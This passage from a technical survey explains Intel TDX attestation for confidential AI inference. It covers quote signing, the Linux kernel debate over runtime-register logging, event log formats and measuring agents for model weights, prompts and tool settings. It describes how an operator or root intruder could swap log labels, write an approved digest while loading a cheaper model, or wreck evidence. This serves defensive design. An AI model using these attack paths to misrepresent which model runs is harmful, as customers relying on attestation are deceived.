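5. The host passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small isolated program that runs under SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single applications. The enclave executes the instruction EVERIFYREPORT2, which checks the code without revealing the key.
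6. If the check passes, the enclave signs the report's contents with its attestation key, and the host returns the quote to the guest.

The host passes the report out and the quote back, so it can delay or drop either one. If it changes RTMR3 in the report, the block containing RTMR3 no longer matches its hash in the header. If it also changes the header, the authentication code no longer matches.

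The verifier then has to trace the attestation key back to Intel. The quoting enclave generates this key at random when it first starts. Intel's provisioning certification enclave confirms that the quoting enclave is genuine and certifies the public attestation key by signing it with the machine's provisioning certification key. Intel issues a certificate for the provisioning certification key. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, notes that the quote carries both certificates. The verifier follows this chain from Intel's root to the quote before it checks the nonce and registers.

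A genuine report can also fail the enclave's check if the processor's key changes between steps 3 and 5. This happens when the host moves the guest to another machine, or updates the processor's microcode or the TDX module. Intel recommends requesting a new report, three to five times if necessary.

Other fields in the report also affect how far a verifier can trust the registers. The attributes field shows whether the guest is in debug mode, like the debugging bit in SEV-SNP's guest policy. SERVTD_HASH shows whether the host has attached a service domain, such as the one that moves guests between machines. The host can attach one without the guest's approval. The report also gives the version of the TDX module that built the guest and the version now running, because Intel allows module updates while a guest is running.

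On newer processors with a built-in security engine, a special TDX guest can replace the quoting enclave, and the engine certifies that guest's key. *td scope metadata*, a list of the module's data fields, has entries for a quote that a guest receives directly from the module, so Intel appears to be adding another way to get quotes. These changes affect which component signs the quote, but the extend rule stays the same.

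### Comparison with a TPM

| | TPM 2.0 in a PC | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime registers | At least 24 for each hash algorithm | 4 |
| Hash algorithms | SHA-256, SHA-384 and optionally others | SHA-384 |
| Reset while the machine runs | PCRs 16 and 23, and some others under special conditions | None |
| Location | Separate chip | Module on the main processor |
| What the signature covers | One digest over the registers the verifier selects | The value of every register |
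| Count of restarts | In the quote | None |

TDX uses one hash algorithm for these registers, so there is no second bank that could be left empty for an attacker to fill. The registers are also not on a separate chip that an attacker could reset through its wiring, although the memory bus that TEE.fail tapped is still exposed.

The missing restart count weakens the before-and-after check that Sailer and colleagues proposed for IMA. An operator could take one quote, rebuild the guest with a different model, rebuild it again with the approved one, and take a second quote with identical registers. To make this detectable, measured guest software can create a key at start-up that never leaves the guest's memory and put the key's digest in the report data of both quotes, since a rebuilt guest would have a different key.

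### When all the AI artifacts share RTMR3

On a PC, an operator could put the server, weights, prompt template and agent settings in four different registers. With TDX they normally share RTMR3. Suppose a service uses 3 approved server builds, 4 models, 20 prompt templates and 10 sets of agent settings. With separate registers, the verifier needs 3 + 4 + 20 + 10 = 37 reference values. If the service extends RTMR3 with one of each, in a fixed order, the register has

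3 × 4 × 20 × 10 = 2,400

acceptable values. Replaying the event log brings the number back to 37, since the verifier can compare each entry separately, but the verifier can no longer do without the log.

When different kinds of digest share RTMR3, only the labels in the log identify them, whereas any digest in a register reserved for weights must be a weights digest. If a server loads a cheaper model, c, and also records the approved manifest, w, as an ordinary data file, the operator can swap the two labels in the log and the replay still succeeds. Hashing the kind together with the digest, as systemd does with its labelled strings, prevents this.

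An auditor who wants to check only the weights must also receive the digest of every prompt template, and could guess short templates from their digests. The operator can prevent this by adding a random string to each template before hashing it, and can disclose the string to anyone entitled to read the prompt.

If any program extends RTMR3 without adding a log entry, verifiers can no longer reproduce the register's digest from the log. The weights, settings and prompts recorded there all become unverifiable until the operator rebuilds the guest. The platform itself may also extend RTMR3. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), a design for containers in TDX guests, uses the register for the configuration and public key of its own attestation agent. An AI service on such a platform has to add its entries to a log that already contains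 the platform's.

Using RTMR2 as well would partly solve this problem. According to a comment in Intel's Linux patch, users can extend registers above RTMR1, so a service could record rare events such as new weights in RTMR2 and frequent ones such as prompt changes in RTMR3. But losing a log entry for RTMR2 would then also spoil the evidence for the kernel.

Intel's current specification contains two optional functions that depend on these values. The first, TDG.MR.ASSIGNSVNS, takes a signed structure that lists the relevant registers and a security version, and the report then shows the signer. A verifier could accept any state that the model's publisher had signed, without keeping a list of 2,400 values. The second, TDG.MR.KEY.GET, derives encryption keys as SEV-SNP's firmware does, but the guest can also include runtime registers in the calculation. If it includes RTMR3, every new entry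 in that register changes the key. The service therefore has to request the key at the same point in each start-up, after recording the server and before recording a prompt template that may have changed since the last run.

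## Opening the TDX registers to programs in the guest (2024–2025)

Only the kernel of a TDX guest can execute the instruction that extends a runtime register. Until 2025 the standard Linux kernel gave other programs no way to request an extension, so an inference server could not record a model in RTMR3 even though the TDX module supported extending it. Developers discussed a common interface from January 2024 to May 2025. They disagreed largely about the event log, and the version they merged does not keep one.

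### The January 2024 proposal

Ortiz (2024), in *tsm*, proposed one interface for three designs with runtime registers: Intel TDX, Arm's CCA, and CoVE, which is meant for RISC-V processors. In each design, the guest can extend a register by passing a digest and a register number, and can read the register back. Ortiz's patches provided both operations through files but kept no event log.

James Bottomley, a kernel developer, replied that the interface was unusable without a log. He also wanted the kernel to write the log, because the log and the register can stop matching if a program updates them in separate steps. He proposed that the program pass the kernel a complete log entry containing the digest and register number. The kernel would then extend the register and store the entry in one operation, much as IMA already does for files.

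In the reply *Re*, Intel engineer Middleton (2024) described the main use for the interface, in which a trusted agent in the guest measures container images and extends a register with the results. Software that runs containers mostly works outside the kernel, so the agent needs access to the register from there too. Bottomley agreed that such records were useful, but pointed to a demonstration by Keylime, an open-source attestation project, that measured containers with IMA so that a verifier had to trust only the kernel.

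He also warned against repeating the old mistake of thinking that extending TPM registers without logging was enough. If a virtual machine starts several containers and nobody logs the order, the verifier has to try every possible order, which for eight containers means 40,320.

Two other Intel engineers disagreed with him about the log. Sathyanarayanan Kuppuswamy wanted programs to pass only a digest and a register number, and each hardware vendor's driver to keep the log. Cedric Xing argued in *Re* (2024) that the kernel did not need to keep a log. He pointed out that the kernel's own function for extending TPM registers writes no log, and that IMA maintains its list separately. He later cited systemd as a program that already logs its own measurements.

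Xing suggested that programs coordinate through flock, a Linux call that lets one program at a time hold an exclusive lock on a file. Each program would extend the register only while holding the lock on the log. He conceded that a malicious process could hold the lock forever or write nonsense into the log, but argued that a guest containing such a process is already untrustworthy and that a sensible verifier would reject it.

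Bottomley asked where this log file would be and who would own it. He said accepting a log entry was no more complicated for the kernel than accepting a digest, so Linux should choose the interface that programs could not misuse. Dan Williams, who maintains the kernel's shared code for attestation reports, agreed. In his experience, interfaces that relied on programs to behave well usually needed stricter rules later.

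Xing's security argument is sound, because a kernel log would not stop a privileged program from submitting a false entry. Bottomley's argument is about accidents. Locking is easy to get right if a guest has only one measuring agent. If several programs from different suppliers share a register, they must all use the same log file and lock, and flock does not stop a program that ignores the lock.

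### The kernel log that Linux did not adopt

Xing (2024), in *[PATCH RFC 0/3] tsm*, did propose a kernel log that September, with a separate file for each register. A program would submit a line of text, and the kernel would hash it, extend the register with the hash and store the line. An entry marked SYNC would record the register's value when Linux took over, so that a verifier could connect the new log to the firmware's.

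The log was optional because a program could still write a digest straight to the register, and one such write would have left the kernel's log incomplete. The series therefore offered the method Bottomley wanted but did not guarantee the complete log he wanted from it.

Bottomley objected again, this time because the text format would make it harder to support TPMs later. AMD planned to use a virtual TPM for measurements after launch, and Microsoft relied partly on one even for TDX guests. Qinkun Bao of Google answered that a virtual TPM adds much more code that customers have to trust. He also noted that TDX guests on Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud already supported runtime registers. Williams did not think Linux had to choose between a virtual TPM and the hardware registers, since the virtual TPM could pass its measurements on to them.

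Xing (2025), in *[PATCH 0/4] tsm*, left out the log. Kuppuswamy asked Xing why. A reviewer of the second version, in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Re*, asked again why extension alone was acceptable for now. Xing gives no reason in the introductions to the first and third versions. The dispute over formats may have contributed, because Linux tries to keep any interface that programs depend on, so a log format would have been hard to change later.

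Reviewers also questioned the rest of the interface. Dave Hansen of Intel asked how it would help users, and whether it belonged in debugfs, where Linux keeps debugging aids that developers do not promise to maintain. Xing answered that any program that makes runtime measurements has to extend a register. Middleton explained that a relying party usually wants to know which application is running, but an ordinary report shows only that the machine started cleanly. Dionna Glaze said Google wanted the interface for Confidential Space and Kubernetes Engine.

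Two more reviewers, Mikko Ylinen and Kai Huang, accepted the need to extend registers but doubted that programs needed to read them through files. A report already contains every value, and Huang noted that nobody can verify a single value without the full report. Xing replied that a program in the guest has to trust its kernel anyway. That holds for local programs, but a remote verifier still needs a signed quote.

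In *[PATCH v3 0/5] tsm-mr*, Xing (2025) moved the files from a general directory to the TDX driver's own directory, because register names differ between processor makers. The shared part became a library that other drivers can use, and the Linux kernel documentation describes it in *Measurement Registers*. According to the Linux kernel's change history, Williams committed the library on 8 May 2025 and four days later merged it into his branch for version 6.16.

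### The files in Linux 6.16

All the files are in the directory /sys/devices/virtual/misc/tdx_guest/measurements. Each contains 48 bytes of raw binary data. The table follows the descriptions in the Linux kernel documentation (2025).

| File | Access | What a read returns |
|---|---|---|
| `rtmr0:sha384`, `rtmr1:sha384`, `rtmr2:sha384`, `rtmr3:sha384` | Read and write | The register's current value |
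| `mrtd:sha384` | Read only | The launch digest |
| `mrconfigid` | Read only | The identifier for the operating system or runtime configuration |
| `mrowner` | Read only | The identifier for the guest's owner |
| `mrownerconfig` | Read only | The identifier for the owner's workload |

The suffix gives the hash algorithm. If a future TDX module supports a second algorithm, Linux can add a second file for the same register without breaking older programs. The last three files have no suffix because the host can put any 48 bytes in those fields.

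The read-only files simplify the launch checks because a program that checks an artifact manifest against MROWNERCONFIG can read the value from a file instead of extracting it from a report. Xing mentioned AMD's host data as another value that Linux could offer this way, but the merged series connected only the TDX driver, so a program in an SEV-SNP guest still had to request a report to read host data.

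A write to one of the four RTMR files extends the corresponding register. The program must write exactly 48 bytes, starting at offset 0, or the kernel returns EINVAL. A program that keeps the file open has to return to offset 0 before each new write, because an ordinary write moves the file position forward by 48 bytes.

In the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.16'*, the driver then passes the digest to the TDX module and, if the call succeeds, marks its saved copy of the registers as out of date. The next time a program reads an RTMR file, the driver requests a fresh report from the module and takes the values from it. One lock covers extensions and reports, so a report cannot capture a half-finished extension.

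The driver stores no log entries. It passes the register and digest to the kernel's tracing system, which an administrator can switch on for debugging, but no register protects those traces.

### Recording a manifest in RTMR3

Suppose a measuring agent has to record a manifest that lists the digests of the weights and the inference server. The agent has already checked the files against the manifest, and no other program in this guest uses RTMR3. In the commands below, `$MR` stands for the full path of the file `rtmr3:sha384`.

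1. Open the log and lock it with `exec 9>>/var/log/rtmr3.log` and `flock 9`. Other programs that use the same lock now have to wait.
2. Hash the manifest with `openssl dgst -sha384 -binary manifest.json > w.bin`. The result, w, is 48 bytes long. The `-binary` option matters because the register file needs the raw bytes, not 96 hexadecimal characters.
3. Save the register's current value with `cat "$MR" > before.bin`. Here it is 48 zero bytes.
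4. Extend the register with `dd if=w.bin of="$MR" bs=48 conv=notrunc`, which sends all 48 bytes in one write. If the command fails, stop without logging anything.
5. Append a log line with `echo "rtmr3 $(xxd -p -c 48 w.bin) manifest.json" >&9`, and run `sync` so that the line reaches the disk.
6. Read the register again with `cat "$MR" > after.bin`.
7. Recompute the value with `cat before.bin w.bin | sha384sum` and compare it with the output of `xxd -p -c 48 after.bin`.
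8. Release the lock with `flock -u 9` and start the server.

The comparison in step 7 should succeed because

after = SHA-384(before ‖ w)

If it fails, another program probably extended RTMR3 between the two reads without taking the lock. The agent should then stop, because the log is already missing an entry.

Step 7 provides evidence only to the agent. To get evidence for a customer, a program creates a directory under /sys/kernel/config/tsm/report, writes 64 bytes of report data, including the customer's nonce, to `inblob` in that directory, and reads the quote from `outblob`. The customer can then replay the log and compare the result with RTMR3 in the quote.

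The program should hold the lock while it requests the quote and copies the log. Otherwise it might request the quote after step 4 and copy the log before step 5. The quote would then cover an extension that is missing from the log.

### A crash between the write and the log line

Suppose the agent crashes after step 4 but before step 5. The log is empty, and RTMR3 contains

R₁ = SHA-384(0 ‖ w)

The system restarts the agent, which runs all eight steps again. It extends the register with w a second time, giving

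R₂ = SHA-384(R₁ ‖ w)

and writes one log line. Replaying that line gives R₁, but the quote contains R₂. The verifier has to reject the log and everything the agent adds to it later, even though the approved model is running.

The verifier may be able to repair the log by guessing. It inserts a digest it knows at one position, replays the log, and tries again with another digest or position. With 50 log lines and the 37 reference values of the earlier example, it needs at most 51 × 37 = 1,887 attempts. If an attempt reproduces the quoted value, the verifier has found the missing entry, barring a hash collision. If the missing digest belongs to a prompt template the verifier has never seen, the search fails, and the verifier cannot explain the register's value until the operator rebuilds the guest.

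Writing the log line first makes recovery easier because, if the agent crashes before the extension, the digest is already on disk. On restart, the agent replays its log with and without the last line and compares both results with RTMR3. If the register matches only the replay without the last line, the agent extends the register with that line's digest and continues. Read access to the register, which Ylinen and Huang thought unnecessary, makes this check simple.

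With Bottomley's interface, the agent would not need a recovery procedure, because it would make a single call and the kernel would carry out both steps even if the agent crashed in the meantime. If the kernel itself crashed, the guest would normally have to be rebuilt, and both the registers and the kernel's log would start over.

### Who may write

By default, every program in the guest can read the files, but only root can write to the four RTMR files (Unix mode 0644). The other files are read-only (mode 0444). An agent that extends RTMR3 therefore normally runs as root, unless an administrator has given its account write access to the file.

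Root can write to all four registers, including RTMR0 and RTMR1, which the comment in Intel's patch had left out. A faulty program with root access could therefore extend the registers that contain the boot measurements.

The kernel does not check that the 48 bytes are the hash of anything. Any root process can write the published digest of an approved manifest without having the model on the machine. It cannot remove an earlier entry, because no function resets an RTMR. If the agent has already recorded a cheaper model, an intruder cannot hide that record by writing the approved digest afterward.

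If the intruder gains root access before the agent has recorded anything, they can stop the agent, write the approved digest themselves and load the cheaper model. RTMR3 then has the same value as in a guest running the approved model. An intruder who arrives later can also load another model without recording it. RTMR3 is therefore evidence about the model only if the verifier has good reason to believe that no unapproved program ran as root. The launch digest and boot registers support that belief, but they cover only the software that the guest measured at startup.

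An intruder can also destroy evidence by writing 48 random bytes to RTMR3 and logging nothing, because no verifier can guess the missing entry. Xing's argument applies to this attack, since the verifier rejects a guest that really has been compromised. The operator cannot use the machine until it is rebuilt, but the customer does not accept a false claim.

Application authors also have to check whether their platform already uses RTMR3, as the dstack design for Kubernetes does. The kernel keeps no log, so an application that writes directly to RTMR3 on such a platform has to log its own entries and give them to the verifier. The verifier must also know the order in which the application and platform made their entries. If the platform extends the register again after the application does, they need to either share one log or give each entry a sequence number.

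## Event log formats and how they name weights, prompts and agent settings (2020–2026)

Linux keeps no log for the TDX registers, so every program that extends them has to choose a format for its own log entries. The format matters because digests look random, and a verifier can tell the digest of a weights manifest from that of a prompt template only by the log entry for each.

A log format must define how a record is encoded as bytes, which of those bytes are hashed into the digest, and what the fields mean. IMA's binary log has a clear encoding, but its digest leaves out part of the record. Trusted Computing Group's *Canonical Event Log Format* (2020) breaks down IMA's record for the program systemd. The record is 111 bytes long, and the kernel hashed only the 73 that hold the file's digest and path. The other 38 include the template name, ima-ng. Anyone who can edit the log can therefore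 change the template name without making the replay fail, and a careless parser will then read the 73 bytes using the wrong layout.

IMA's template hash covers the length of each field, and by default the kernel writes these lengths in its processor's byte order. Two machines with opposite byte orders therefore record different template hashes for the same file and path. *IMA Event Log Format* (2026) adds that no standard exists for sending an IMA log to a verifier.

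### The Canonical Event Log

The Trusted Computing Group began drafting a common format in 2018 that could hold records from several older logs. It released the format for public review in December 2020, then published version 1.0 in February 2022 and version 1.1 in October 2025. Firmware logs have no record numbers because the records are stored in memory in the order the firmware measured them. An operating system's log can grow too large for the machine, and once software moves parts of it elsewhere, a record's position no longer gives its place in the sequence.

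Each record in the Canonical Event Log has four fields.

| Field | Contents | Rule in the 2020 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | Place in the sequence | Starts at 0 when the TPM starts afresh, with a separate count for each register |
| Register | Number of a PCR, or of a storage slot that software can extend | One register per record |
| Digests | The value sent to the register, one for each hash algorithm | Never the register's resulting value |
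| Content | A type number and the data for that type | Whoever owns the type decides which parts to hash |

The draft gives two binary encodings, and the format also has a JSON encoding. The simpler binary encoding writes every field as a one-byte type, a four-byte length and a value. In the draft's example, a record for the program /bin/foo takes 91 bytes: 9 for the record number, 9 for the register number, 30 for a SHA-1 digest, and 43 for the content, which holds the path and the file's digest. The other binary encoding is CBOR, a compact format similar to JSON.

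Changing a record's encoding can add a step for the verifier even if no information is lost. In the /bin/foo record, the digest covers all 43 bytes of the content, including the types and lengths. A verifier who receives the same record as JSON has to rebuild those 43 bytes before hashing them.

The format has four content types: its own management events, PC firmware events, and two forms of IMA record. They differ in how much the digest protects. For firmware events, Trusted Computing Group and Google Cloud both warn that an attacker can freely change the event type, and Trusted Computing Group adds that an attacker can also freely change some of the contents. *Event Log Library* (Mutai, 2025) describes the digest in a firmware log as computed over the event data, which is true only for some event types. When the firmware measures its own code, the digest covers the code, and nothing verifies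 the event data, which describes that code.

A digest also doesn't show what a field means. One management event records the time as a number, and the 2020 draft gives the unit as seconds in two places and milliseconds in a third. The value 1,767,225,600 is the start of 2026 if read as seconds and a day in January 1970 if read as milliseconds, but the bytes and digest are the same either way.

None of the four types is for model weights, prompts or agent settings. The group's summary of version 1.1 still lists only management events, PC firmware and IMA as examples of content.

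### Whether a verifier must know every type

In February 2024, the developers discussing the TDX registers considered the Canonical Event Log format for the kernel's log. Xing argued against it on the Linux kernel mailing list for two reasons. First, the specification assigns a number to each content type, but systemd has no number and uses the string "systemd" instead. Only the JSON encoding can hold a string there, so in Xing's view systemd's log was not a Canonical Event Log, although systemd's developers described it as a subset of one. Second, each content type has its own rule for which bytes to hash, so a verifier has to know every type in a log before it can check the whole log.

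Bottomley preferred the firmware's format, which has a register number, an event tag, a list of digests, and data of any length. He called IMA's separate format an old mistake and thought IMA records could move into the firmware format if people agreed on the tags. Xing answered that developers can define tags only for applications that already exist.

Xing proposed that a program pass the kernel a register number and an already encoded log entry. The kernel would hash the whole entry as received, extend the register with the result, and append the entry to the log. A verifier could then recompute every digest without interpreting any entry. Xing's other suggestion was that the kernel keep no log. Williams objected to this on the Linux kernel mailing list, saying it would mean "infinite userspace log formats" and that the kernel would be giving up its job of offering programs a stable interface.

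A standard verifier can replay the digests in systemd's log because every record contains them, so Xing's claim that it can never check the log's integrity is too strong. However, the verifier cannot confirm that content of an unfamiliar type produced the recorded digest. Hashing whole entries solves this problem.

When a log format hashes whole entries, the verifier can check the log against the register without a list of entry types. It still needs such a list to decide whether the entries are acceptable, because an entry it doesn't understand could record a second model, as could an unidentified file in IMA's log. The verifier must reject a machine with such an entry unless it has another reason to think the entry harmless, such as having read the source code of every program that can write to the register.

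In March 2024 Xing returned to the Linux kernel mailing list with a design he had developed with people at Intel and Alibaba. He had written it for Confidential Containers, and believed it conformed to the Canonical Event Log and was general enough for the kernel. The formats in use for runtime registers come instead from products that run containers.

### Google Confidential Space: numbered event types

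Confidential Space is a Google Cloud service that runs a customer's container in a confidential VM. The code library *cel* (2025) defines the service's events. It follows a draft of the Canonical Event Log (CEL), with two additions. It uses content type 80 for its own events, a number that still has to be reserved in the specification, according to a code comment. It also marks a TDX register with the number 108, with the comment "not in the CEL spec".

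Within type 80, a second number identifies the event.

| Number | Event | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Image reference | The name under which the service requested the container image |
| 1 | Image digest | The digest of that image |
| 2 | Restart policy | Whether the container restarts after it stops |
| 3 | Image ID | The image's identifier |
| 4 | Argument | One command-line argument |
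| 5 | Environment variable | One setting, as name=value |
| 6, 7 | Override argument, override variable | Settings that replace or add to those in the image |
| 8 | Launch separator | Nothing if the launch succeeded, otherwise an error message |
| 9 | Memory monitor | The state of memory monitoring |
| 10 | GPU mode | The confidential computing mode of the graphics processor |

These events go into PCR 13 on a machine with a TPM and into RTMR3 on a TDX machine. The library hashes the entire content field. For the argument `--dtype=int8`, which makes an inference server load weights at low precision, the hashed bytes in hexadecimal are

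`50 00 00 00 11 | 04 00 00 00 0c | "--dtype=int8"`

The first group encodes type 80 and a length of 17 bytes, and the second encodes event 4 and a length of 12 bytes. If an operator changes the 04 to 05 in the log to present the argument as an environment variable, the digest no longer matches the content.

The library's Replay function uses only the digests in the log. A separate function, VerifyDigests, checks a record's digest by recomputing it from the record's content. A verifier that calls only Replay therefore confirms the list of digests but not the arguments recorded with them.

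The argument events record the server's command line, which IMA's log leaves out. But the schema has no event type for weights. If the weights are inside the container image, the image digest covers them. If the server downloads a model named in an argument, the log holds only the name, and the files behind that name can change. By contrast, the schema records both the name and the digest of the container image.

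The log also records arguments and environment variables in full. A verifier can easily check a system prompt passed as an environment variable, but everyone who receives the log can read it. To keep the prompt private, an operator would have to pass its digest instead and have the server check the prompt against the digest.

### Confidential Containers: domain, operation and content

The Attestation Agent in Confidential Containers accepts entries from the application at run time. According to the project's documentation, *Runtime Attestation*, the application posts three strings to a local web address: a domain, an operation and a content. The agent extends a register, adds the strings to its event log, and sends the log to the verifier along with the hardware evidence. An inference server could post

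```
{"domain":"example.org/model","operation":"load-weights","content":"sha384:7d02…91ac"}
```

The domain and operation give the context, and the application's author decides what they mean. The schema can therefore record weights, prompts, tools or anything else, but a verifier must be set up to interpret each application's terms.

The operator has to enable the log in both the guest's kernel command line and the init-data file. In a direct boot, launch values cover both, so a verifier that receives an empty log can check whether logging was enabled. The configuration identifies a register by its TPM number, which the agent translates. On TDX, number 17 usually means RTMR3.

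In the documentation's sample log entry, the verifier's output gives the recorded line as "test test test", the three strings joined by spaces, and reports that the digest matches the event. However, the raw event in the same output decodes to "test test teszzzt". Somebody probably edited the sample by hand. Still, a policy should check the raw bytes against the digest and then read its fields from those bytes, not from the copy shown beside them.

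The sample request includes no password, so this interface may be open to any program that can reach the local address, whereas only root can write to the kernel's register files by default. The domain string names the application an entry belongs to, but the program that sends the entry chooses that string.

### dstack: a name and a payload

dstack gives each event a name and a payload. *shade-attestation 0.1.1*, a verifier library written by a third party, notes that dstack uses one event type, 134217729, for all of its events, so the type number distinguishes nothing and the name does all the work. dstack computes the digest as

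SHA-384(type ‖ ":" ‖ name ‖ ":" ‖ payload)

and extends RTMR3 with it.

The library looks specifically for the names `compose-hash` and `key-provider`. According to zkSecurity's audit of dstack, `compose-hash` is the hash of app_compose.json, which describes the application's containers, and dstack records it before obtaining the keys for stored data and network connections. Applications can add their own events while running.

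Since the payload is in the log, a verifier can replay the register once and then test a single event. To check the application, it hashes its own copy of `app_compose.json` and compares the result with the `compose-hash` payload. It doesn't need a reference value for RTMR3 as a whole, which would be hard to predict because some events differ between boots.

The event covers only the text of the file. If the file identifies the inference server's image by a tag such as "latest", the image's owner can later move the tag to different software without changing `compose-hash`. To pin the software to one version, the file has to give the image's digest. The same applies to weights that a container downloads by name.

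### Formats made for AI

The formats with fields for AI models come mostly from software publishing. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing format, first released in 2025, provides a signed list of every file in a model with its digest, so the list could serve directly as a weights manifest. Bills of materials, which list the components of a software product, gained entries for AI models in CycloneDX 1.5 (2023) and SPDX 3.0 (2024). Both can hold a model's digest and describe its training, but those versions had no dedicated field for a system prompt or for the tools an agent may call. These formats describe what a publisher released. To show what a machine loaded, a measuring agent would record the digest of the signed list in a register, and the verifier would fetch the list.

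Engineers have also submitted drafts to the IETF that would add claims about AI agents, such as a hash of the model, to the Entity Attestation Token, a signed format for attestation claims. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed, so a draft does not by itself commit anyone to using these claims.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for AI agents, reports that standard formats for agents' audit logs are emerging but that none is widely adopted. One system in the survey, AuditableLLM, records each model update, including fine-tuning and the removal of learned data, in an entry cryptographically linked to the previous one. The survey concludes that nobody can feasibly change an entry undetected. However, an owner who controls the whole chain can alter an early entry and recompute all the later ones, unless a hardware register or an outside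 party already holds the old final hash.

Research designs have mostly chosen their own labels. Imamura lists three places where a measured server could put its weights digest. In an IMA log, the label is a file path, and in the log behind an RTMR, it is whatever the server wrote. Report data has no label, so the verifier must know from the server's source code what the 64 bytes mean. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the base model and its adapter into one digest, so a verifier cannot recognise a familiar base model under a new adapter. In its design, the owner of a private system prompt publishes a commitment that verifiers can compare with the attested hash.

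*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) fixes the model revision and the digests of the weights, tokenizer and configuration in the container image, so the verifier finds the names and digests there and needs no log entry for the model. A loader in the image checks the downloaded files against these digests before it lets vLLM, the inference server, use them. The operator has to build and publish a new image for every new model.

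### One log for a model, a prompt and a tool configuration

Suppose an operator with a TDX guest wants to log the four-shard model, prompt template and agent settings from the SEV-SNP example. No existing schema has fields for all of them, so the operator defines one, in which a measuring agent writes a line of JSON for each artifact:

```
{"digest":"b19d…44e0","kind":"weights","name":"base","schema":"example.org/ai/1"}
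{"digest":"66a1…b8d2","kind":"prompt","name":"support","schema":"example.org/ai/1"}
{"digest":"f45c…9e37","kind":"tools","name":"agent","schema":"example.org/ai/1"}
```

The first digest is that of a manifest listing the four shards. With a separate line for each shard, a verifier would have to know from elsewhere how many to expect, whereas the manifest's digest fixes the complete list. The agent hashes each line exactly as written, giving d₁, d₂ and d₃, and extends RTMR3 with them in order:

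RTMR3 = H(H(H(0 ‖ d₁) ‖ d₂) ‖ d₃)

where H is SHA-384. The verifier hashes the three lines it received and replays them against the quote before it parses the JSON. It then hashes its copy of the manifest, compares the result with the first line, and checks the four shards in the manifest against the publisher's list.

**Canonical encoding.** The third line depends on the exact bytes of the tool configuration. An agent with no tools might have the file `{}`, whose SHA-256 digest begins 44136fa3. Many text editors add a line break at the end, which changes the digest to one beginning ca3d163b, although any JSON parser still reads the same empty object. Changing the spacing or the order of the keys, or writing 1.0 for 1, also changes the digest without changing the settings. If the service keeps its tool configuration in a database and rewrites the file at each start, a software update that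 reorders the keys makes every verifier reject a machine whose settings haven't changed.

A canonical encoding allows only one way to write each value. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published as RFC 8785 in 2020, removes spaces between elements, sorts the keys, and sets one format for numbers and special characters. It handles numbers as double-precision values, so integers above about nine quadrillion can lose their last digits. Storing a 64-bit random seed as a string avoids this loss.

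The scheme also assumes that no key appears twice in an object. Given `{"write":false,"write":true}`, some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so the verifier might read that the agent cannot write files when the server allows it to. The measuring agent should reject any file with duplicate keys.

Canonical encoding is needed only when someone rebuilds the JSON from its values. If the operator gives the verifier the original file, both can hash its bytes directly, as Xing proposed for log entries. This is simpler and less error-prone, but the operator must keep every version of the file exactly as the agent hashed it.

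Joining fields into one string can make two different entries identical. In dstack's formula, an event named `prompt` with the payload `test:66a1…b8d2` produces the same bytes as an event named `prompt:test` with the payload `66a1…b8d2`. If a verifier ignores events named `prompt:test` because they come from harmless experiments, an operator could record a live prompt in the first form, then rewrite the log entry in the second, and the replay would still succeed. Software can prevent this by refusing colons in names. Confidential Containers separates fields with spaces, so its domain and operation must not contain any.

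The Canonical Event Log encoding avoids the problem by putting a length before each field. The name `prompt` would begin with the length 6 and `prompt:test` with the length 11, so the hashed bytes differ before the text starts. In the JSON lines above, the quotation marks prevent the same problem, provided the encoder escapes any quotation mark inside a value.

**Type labels.** In the example, the hashed line includes the `kind` field, so swapping labels would change the hash, as it would with systemd's labelled strings. The `schema` field distinguishes these entries from those of another program that shares RTMR3 and might use the kind "tools" to mean command-line utilities. The table compares these lines with a log in which the agent extends the register with only a file's digest and writes the label beside it.

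| What someone changes in the log | Label outside the hash | Whole line hashed |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the digest of the weights | Replay fails | Replay fails |
| Swaps the labels of two entries | Replay succeeds | Replay fails |
| Gives a prompt another name | Replay succeeds | Replay fails |
| Adds a space to a line | Replay succeeds | Replay fails, though the meaning is the same |

The last row is the price of hashing whole lines: any program that stores or forwards the log must leave every byte alone.

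A strict verifier also rejects a schema or kind it doesn't recognize. If this service later adds a customer's adapter, the operator has to publish version 2 of the schema, with a kind for adapters, and wait for customers to update their verifiers. If the operator logs an adapter before then, strict verifiers will reject the guest until the operator rebuilds it.

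## Software in the guest that measures artifacts before loading them (2022–2026)

In a confidential VM, a measuring agent creates the log entries for an AI model. The agent is a program that hashes each artifact and extends a register with the hash before any other program uses the artifact. Even if the entries replay correctly, a verifier has reason to trust them only if it has reason to trust the agent.

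### The chain from the hardware to the weights

Trust in the agent comes from the software that started before it. dstack, which runs containers in TDX guests, is a useful example because zkSecurity (2025), a firm that audited it for its maker, Phala Network, described its start-up in detail:

1. The TDX module hashes the virtual firmware into MRTD while the host builds the guest.
2. As the guest boots, RTMR1 takes in the kernel and the initrd. RTMR2 takes in the kernel command line, which contains the root hash of the system disk.
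3. The initrd uses this root hash to open the system disk with dm-verity.
4. A setup program on that disk hashes the application file, `app_compose.json`, and extends RTMR3 with the result.
5. Docker starts the containers, and software in one of them loads the weights.

The table lists the verifier's check for each link, and what a hostile host could do if nothing covered that link.

| Link | Verifier's check | If the link is missing, the host can supply |
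|---|---|---|
| Firmware | MRTD equals the value for the published firmware | Firmware that logs the approved kernel and starts another |
| Kernel and initrd | RTMR1 equals the value for the published build | An initrd that opens the disk without dm-verity |
| System disk | The command line in RTMR2 contains the published root hash | A measuring agent that logs any digest the operator likes |
| Application file | The entry in RTMR3 matches the verifier's copy, which names images by digest | Other containers |
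| Weights | A digest in the application file, an image or RTMR3 matches the publisher's | A cheaper model |

If one link is missing, the evidence for every later link is worthless, but the evidence for earlier links still holds. For example, if the command line contained no root hash, the host could supply a system disk with an altered agent that extends RTMR3 with the digest of the approved weights but loads a cheaper model. All five register values would still match the ones the verifier expects.

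A matching digest is also of little use unless somebody knows how the measured software behaves. According to Phala, anyone can rebuild dstack's operating system from a given version of its source code and get the same measurements. A tool called dstack-mr then computes the expected register values on a computer without TDX.

### Recent or deep: what the chain forces an attacker to do

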